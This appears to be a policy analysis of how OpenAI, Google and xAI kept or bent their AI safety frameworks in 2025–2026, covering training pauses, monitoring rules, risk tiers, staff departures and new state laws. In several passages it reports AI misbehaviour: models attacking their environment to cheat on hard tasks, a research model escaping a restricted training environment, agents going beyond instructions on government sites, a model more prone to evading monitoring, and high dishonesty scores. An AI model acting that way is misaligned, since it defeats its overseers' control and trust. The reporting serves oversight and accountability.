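| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release, which followed within days | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |

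The July pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. The company did more than the framework required if the July models were below Critical, but if they were Critical, a partial two-week pause was less than the halt it had promised.

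On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that Astra might be Critical. Without waiting for proof, it paused work on the model, except for activity that already met its new controls. Whether this satisfied its promise to halt depends on whether the controls it listed that day, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, counted as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI did not say that they did, and it did not publish a general Critical standard that outsiders could have compared with its safeguards.

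OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, described a rule that may matter more than the pause. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff from three teams get an alert. They are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer with doubts therefore no longer has to prove that something is wrong, as Boisjoly had to at Thiokol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, so managers will have a continuing reason to reduce it.

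According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It was therefore revising the rule while it was still in force. No new version had appeared by early December, although in November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which outlines its safeguards from training to release.

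The largest run resumed on August 28, four days before OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical. Because the company had put its new requirements in place first, it never had to halt a model officially labeled Critical. Similarly, when Anthropic declared in May 2025 that its ASL-3 safeguards were needed, it was already able to provide them. The order may be innocent, since OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for three weeks and says it used the time to gather more evidence. But if developers tend to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold only once they are ready for it, the official date is weak evidence of when the danger began.

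### Was Astra safe enough to release?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind the company's judgment. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Other filters were meant to catch some of the rest. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company admitted the limits would also hinder some legitimate security work.

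OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident. It gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of cases, while Astra attempted none.

The improvement is large, but a score of zero is less reassuring when many copies of a model run at once. OpenAI's announcement did not state how many tests it ran. If it ran 100 and Astra's true rate of cheating was 1 percent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no attempts (0.99^100). At that rate, about 12 of 1,200 agents, the number at work in July, would try to cheat, and agents that can communicate may need only one to find a way out. The test also imitated a failure OpenAI already knew about, so it could reveal little about new ones.

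On September 9 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking why OpenAI had deployed Astra so soon after the break-in. According to the letter, OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to evading monitoring. OpenAI had also called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both can be true because a model can behave better on average and still be harder to catch when it misbehaves. But monitoring was one of the three safeguards OpenAI relied on, so weaker monitoring makes the other two more important.

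### A working commitment or a late reaction?

The August 7 statement is the best evidence that the commitment worked. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, the warning came from OpenAI's own tests, and the company named the threshold in its framework as the reason for acting. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the framework required the slowdown, and that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

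The two-week pause is weaker evidence. It began in July, before the tests on Astra, and OpenAI presented it as a response to the break-in. The company cited both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for its wider slowdown in August. The two came so close together that outsiders cannot separate their effects or know what OpenAI would have done about the Astra results alone.

OpenAI's response in February is a rough comparison. Under the same framework, but with no recent disaster, the company read an inconvenient requirement narrowly. In August it took a possible threshold crossing seriously, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the difference may be that a Critical model is more dangerous than a High one, but the contrast also fits the idea that an incident changed how the company read its own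 rules.

Outsiders can also use a written commitment to put pressure on a company. By July 25 critics were quoting OpenAI's promise to halt in the press and asking whether the company would keep it. Without the written promise, they could still have demanded a pause, but OpenAI could have answered that nobody had agreed when one was due. This may be partly why OpenAI explained each step it took in August in the framework's terms.

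Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, did not believe that any leading developer would slow down much because of a unilateral commitment. OpenAI restarted its largest run less than six weeks after it disclosed the break-in, and it never stopped all development. The delay was too short and had too many causes to refute him, but it is evidence that a company can slow down somewhat on its own. Four days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was not following its closest rival.

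Reactions were fairly favorable. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the company also had a commercial reason to pause, because it needs researchers to build its models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has since called for collective action and government measures to pace development, but it only promised to publish concrete proposals on pacing soon.

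### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new safeguards failed 23 days after the largest run restarted. On September 20, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. Hours later, it again paused training of its latest models. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected it would need to pause again.

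OpenAI had restarted its largest run on the grounds that its training environments now met a higher standard. The escape showed that in at least one of them, the standard was too low or OpenAI had not fully applied it. The escape does not prove that releasing Astra was a mistake, because safeguards on a public product are different from controls on a research system. The second pause, like the first, followed incidents, but OpenAI stopped within days, whereas in early summer it had failed to act on warnings for weeks.

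On September 28, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported a delay, though some have described the release as cancelled. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Jain said it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

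In April 2025 OpenAI gave favorable numbers more weight than testers' doubts about GPT-4o. This time it delayed a release because of researchers' concerns, before the public had used the model. The delay is OpenAI's clearest case of acting on a warning about a particular model before that model did known harm. But circumstances made that decision easier. Training had just stopped, Astra was already on sale, and industry leaders were due to meet President Trump at the White House the next day, so releasing a questionable model would have been unusually embarrassing.

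### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices met new laws in California and Europe. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

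By September OpenAI had not published any tiers. The Midas Project complained that the company had left them out for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the complaint and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

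That reply is reasonable for cyber offense, where OpenAI had assessed Astra thoroughly and given it its highest rating, so a tier would have added little. The reply is less convincing for loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, which was the danger that had led OpenAI to stop training. The gap was largest there, because loss of control is not one of the three categories the Preparedness Framework tracks, although the framework lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, for further research.

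Anyone can check whether a report contains four tiers, whereas the February dispute was about how to interpret a sentence. Leaving the tiers out may have been an oversight, or people may have written the document for regulators while the staff who assess models kept using the old one. The second possibility would be an example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Either way, it seems that three times in a row, nobody with the authority to delay a launch compared the report with the company's own list.

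### Who left, and why

OpenAI lost many of its senior safety staff in 2026. By mid-August the departures included its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both sides agree that senior staff in different teams handle biological, cyber and other risks. OpenAI said that they all report to Jain. Before 2008, some banks divided a risk among departments and nobody added up the total. Whether OpenAI has the same problem depends on whether Jain has the time and authority to add up the risks across teams.

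David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his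 job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The accounts could both be true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an outside evaluator something it needs to know. Each side would then emphasize a different aspect of the same disclosure. OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had disclosed. To test its explanation, it would help to know how it had treated employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety, and whether METR thought it had received anything it should not have.

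Whatever the reason, the dismissals probably raised the career risk of talking to an outside evaluator. Suppose a tester knows something METR would want to hear but is unsure whether the rules allow her to share it. Before October she might have put the chance of losing her job for sharing it at 1 in 200, and now she might put it at 1 in 10, even if she thinks OpenAI's account is probably true. Not knowing exactly what the rules allow could raise her estimate even if she doesn't believe the company punishes honesty. The three researchers said they feared such an effect. OpenAI could reduce it by publishing precise rules on what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside management decide disputed cases.

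This would matter even if nobody inside the company softened a report to executives, because outside investigators depend on staff to tell them where to look. Jackson and Ford were more alarmed by the limits of the investigation into the July incident than by its findings. Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA had the same kind of problem, since their employer had an interest in what they reported.

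None of this is direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders hear a milder version of the truth, as Nokia's did. The people who left or lost their jobs had mostly spoken up, and safety researchers can find other work far more easily than a Finnish phone engineer could. Their departures may still change what leaders hear, because the staff who remain are more likely to be comfortable with the company's decisions. But eleven days before OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers objected, so at least some bad news was still reaching people who could act on it.

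## Google, xAI and the new outside checks on AI developers

Google and xAI, like Anthropic and OpenAI, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks and follow them. In August 2025 xAI released a model that gave dishonest answers far more often than the company's new framework allowed. In February 2026 Google upgraded one of its most capable systems and published no safety results for a week. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws meant to hold developers to such promises, and the White House has persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors.

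### Google's Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use extra computing power on a hard problem. On February 12, 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a "major upgrade" to the mode for subscribers to the company's most expensive plan and for selected researchers and businesses. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic puzzles. Critics compared this with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's main model at the time. The gain is smaller but still large against the previous Deep Think, a fairer comparison, which had scored 45.1 percent, according to Briefly's *Google germinates Gemini 3.1 Pro in ongoing AI model race*.

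Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company assesses a new frontier model for severe risks when first releasing it to outsiders. It also assesses any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

Large jumps in capability matter because of how Google tests its models. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Suppose the critical level is 100 points and the alert threshold is 70. A model that scores 60 is 40 points below the critical level, which is ample if models gain 10 points between rounds but not if a single upgrade adds 45.

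The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had also challenged OpenAI, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

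A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google described the model as "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. The spokesperson's first answer therefore seems to have been wrong, and subscribers had apparently used a new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of an older one.

The test results, which came later, were mostly reassuring. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company ran a full evaluation, largely in Deep Think mode, and found that the model had reached no critical level. On hacking tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google allowed for its higher running cost. But the model also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently, and outside researchers would have wanted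 to know that on February 12. These tests examine whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances, such as how often someone is checking on it.

It is hard to show that Google broke its framework. Google need not repeat an assessment if an earlier one "is still appropriate," which Google itself decides, and it doesn't have to publish results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Google's corrected position: the upgrade did not strictly require a new assessment, but the company did extra testing anyway. Google did not give the dates of those tests in its replies or the model card. If it finished them before February 12, it complied with the framework and failed only to tell anyone, but if it finished them later, users had the model before testing was complete.

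Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had missed the real problem. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, so developers should measure what each model can do at different budgets, such as $1,000 for a single problem. His view implies that a new mode needs no new tests if the developer tested the original model with a large budget. This is a good criticism of safety frameworks in general, but a weaker defense of Google, because Brown assumed that Deep Think still ran on the old model.

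Google had been late before. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused it of "a troubling breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

### xAI's honesty limit

Elon Musk's company xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The company published its first draft framework, xAI (2025), in February 2025. The draft covered only models "not currently in development" and gave most limits as "X%" with an example beside them. xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months but missed that deadline, which the Midas Project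 put at May 10, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a public safety report. The full framework came out on August 20, about three months late by xAI's own schedule and six months late by the one agreed at Seoul.

That framework, xAI (2025), set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In MASK, testers ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

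Six days later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9 percent, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns." It suggested that its safety training might have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer any question that showed no clear intent to do harm. Gallagher summarizes the company's defense as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but xAI did not mention the limit. The framework has no exemption for coding models, and the model card says that people could use this one as a general-purpose chat model.

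xAI might have been able to rely on a clause in the framework that allowed for cases in which the benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a particular test identifies. To do so, it would have had to admit that the model was over the limit and explain the benefits. It did neither, so in effect it waived the limit without recording that it had.

The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* asks how a company worried about losing control of its models could treat coding agents as the safe case. A coding agent edits files and runs programs by itself, so it has more ways to do damage than a chatbot. But a later version of the post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, Grok Code Fast 1 may have been no more dangerous at 72 percent on MASK than it would have been at 49, and the limit was a poor proxy for danger. xAI would then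 have had a good reason to replace the limit before the release, but not to publish it and then ignore it within a week.

The next major model, Grok 4.1, came in just under the 50 percent limit. It was dishonest 49 percent of the time in its reasoning mode and 46 percent in its other mode, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. A pass that narrow is weak evidence that the model's true rate is below the limit, because on a test of 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate was 51 percent would still score below 50 percent about a quarter of the time.

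The February draft also included example limits on knowledge that could help someone build weapons, which xAI left out of the full version. Grok Code Fast 1 would have exceeded three of them. For example, it scored 28.7 percent on a virology test for which the draft suggested a limit of 15 percent. The comparison is rough, because xAI ran these tests with the model's safeguards removed and the draft did not specify whether the limits applied with or without safeguards. Leading models already scored well above some of the limits when xAI wrote the draft, so xAI may have dropped the limits because they were unrealistic.

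### Grading the whole industry

Two attempts to measure how well companies keep their promises cover many more developers. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. xAI never signed the commitments. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

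These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those 11 large technology companies probably did something to protect their most valuable files but disclosed nothing specific. They have a fair reason, since a description of the defenses could help a thief. High scores are also imperfect evidence, because many of the commitments were so vague that the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them, and because a company can document a weak measure thoroughly. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies had carried them out.

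The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, sent a survey to nine companies and collected evidence on them up to June 3, 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

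Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. They found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, which fits the Grok Code Fast 1 case.

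The letter grades look more exact than they are. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, its grade in the previous edition. It would have kept the C+ if one of the seven reviewers had marked it a third of a grade higher. The institute had also added two indicators since the previous edition, on safety incidents and military work, so the two editions did not measure quite the same things.

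Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel included several people already very worried about advanced AI, and that xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the survey. Three of those four failed. The index's finding of "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team at xAI could mean that the company has no such team or that it did not describe one. Answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence both count toward the grade, so the index partly measures whether a company cooperates with the institute and shares its views. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

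Both measurements are still useful for comparing what companies are willing to show outsiders, but they can't establish what happens inside a company that shows little. An outsider needs legal powers or the company's permission to find that out.

### What each new check enforces

Some of the new checks require a company to follow the rules it has written for itself. Others would set rules for it.

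| Check | What it requires | Who decides how much safety is enough | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The company | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
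| **Illinois's SB 315** (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Mostly the company | Set by the state |
| **White House accord** (September 2026) | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | Partly the government, through minimum standards for internal controls | None, because it is voluntary |
| **Industry standards body** (under discussion) | Testing of advanced models before release | The body | Undecided |

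The New York duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Illinois audits are the first that any state has required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A law like SB 53 holds AI developers to limits they set themselves. The law was not yet in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, so xAI risked only criticism. Had xAI released the same model in January 2026, California could have tried to fine it for breaking the limit in its own framework. But California could not have objected if xAI had set that limit at 90 percent.

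SB 53 settles some questions that companies used to decide for themselves. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. xAI had concentrated on events with more than 100 deaths, but it adopted the state's definition in the version of its framework that it wrote to comply with the law (xAI, 2025). The law also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Google's framework did not require this. Whether Google had to publish a summary on February 12 therefore depends partly on whether the Deep Think upgrade was a substantial modification. The claim that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro would have suggested that it was not.

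Audits would help most with promises that are easy to check. An auditor would have needed only a few minutes to notice that risk tiers were missing from three of OpenAI's safety reports, or that a dishonesty rate was 71.9 percent when the limit was 50 percent. A promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level is much harder to audit. Illinois's audits could be as ineffective as Responsible Care's if auditors only compare a company's conduct with the framework the company chose for itself.

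The White House accord goes further in one respect, because the government is due to supply minimum standards. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the December deadline, and that the standards should follow by January 31, 2027. SpaceX's participation matters because it now owns xAI, which stayed out of the 2023 commitments. The timing is awkward, because companies will hire auditors a month before the government has to say what those auditors should check. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

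### Weaker rules and small fines

A law that makes companies obey their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to obey. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which she considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. xAI's honesty limit is a more precise test, because it is a single number that readers can follow through several versions.

xAI kept the limit of 50 percent in the version it finished on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The next version, xAI (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026. It does not mention MASK, and it contains no numerical limit of any kind. A model that lied 71.9 percent of the time would no longer break a stated number.

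The new version is stricter in other ways. xAI now promises to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety, and to do a full assessment at least once a year. It added manipulation to its list of dangers, and its rules on accepting risk no longer mention letting benefits outweigh a bad test result. xAI may have dropped the old limit because someone there agreed that MASK was a poor measure. Much of the new language comes from the European Union's code of practice for AI, so SB 53 may have had little to do with the change. But outsiders could compare the old limit with a published score, and they cannot check whether xAI sincerely thinks a risk is acceptable.

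SB 53 allows this kind of change. A large developer that materially alters its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to approve it. If a legislature required approval before a company could weaken its own rules, companies would have a strong reason to promise very little, because promises would be hard to withdraw. The only reliable way around this problem is a minimum standard set by someone other than the company.

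The fines are also small. The smallest developer that New York's law covers earns $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which is $1 million about every eight minutes.

Suppose a week of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million in sales, and if the developer skipped it, there would be a 50% chance that the state would notice and impose the full $1 million fine. Skipping the tests would save $50 million, while the expected fine would be $500,000. The fine would have to be $100 million for the expected fine to equal the savings.

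This somewhat exaggerates how weak the laws are, because breaking one can have consequences beyond a fine. An official finding that a company broke its safety rules could frighten customers and help investors who want to sue. Managers may also take a legal duty more seriously than the size of the fine suggests, and a state might count one bad release as several violations. Still, these effects depend on the state investigating and publishing what it finds.

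### Who should write the rules?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has argued that SB 53 is arguably stronger for prescribing so little. He says AI changes too quickly for policymakers to know the best standards, and that technologists should lead. The cases here partly support him. If California had written xAI's honesty limit into law in 2025, every developer might now be training its models to pass a test that does little to measure the risk of catastrophe. A law based on the frameworks of 2023 would probably not have covered the effect Brown described, that a model becomes more capable when someone spends more on running it.

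Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but thinks companies have shown that they should not either. She points to accounting in the United States, where a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that companies must follow in their accounts, and a federal regulator oversees it. The board can change a rule without waiting for Congress, while companies are kept from changing the rules to suit their own results. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government would specify the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to compete at finding ways to achieve them. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose which body regulates them, the bodies might also compete by being lenient.

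The proposed industry body would be one way to separate the people who write the standards from those who sell the models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing it in September 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed it in an essay, with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is overseen by a federal regulator. Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, though Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal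 safety standards.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change what companies do. She said they also need agreed ways of measuring danger, a way to report failed tests to others, and a rule requiring companies to fix what the testers find. FINRA has comparable powers because a firm that loses its FINRA membership generally loses its business. An AI standards body whose members could leave, or could release a model that had failed its tests, would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.
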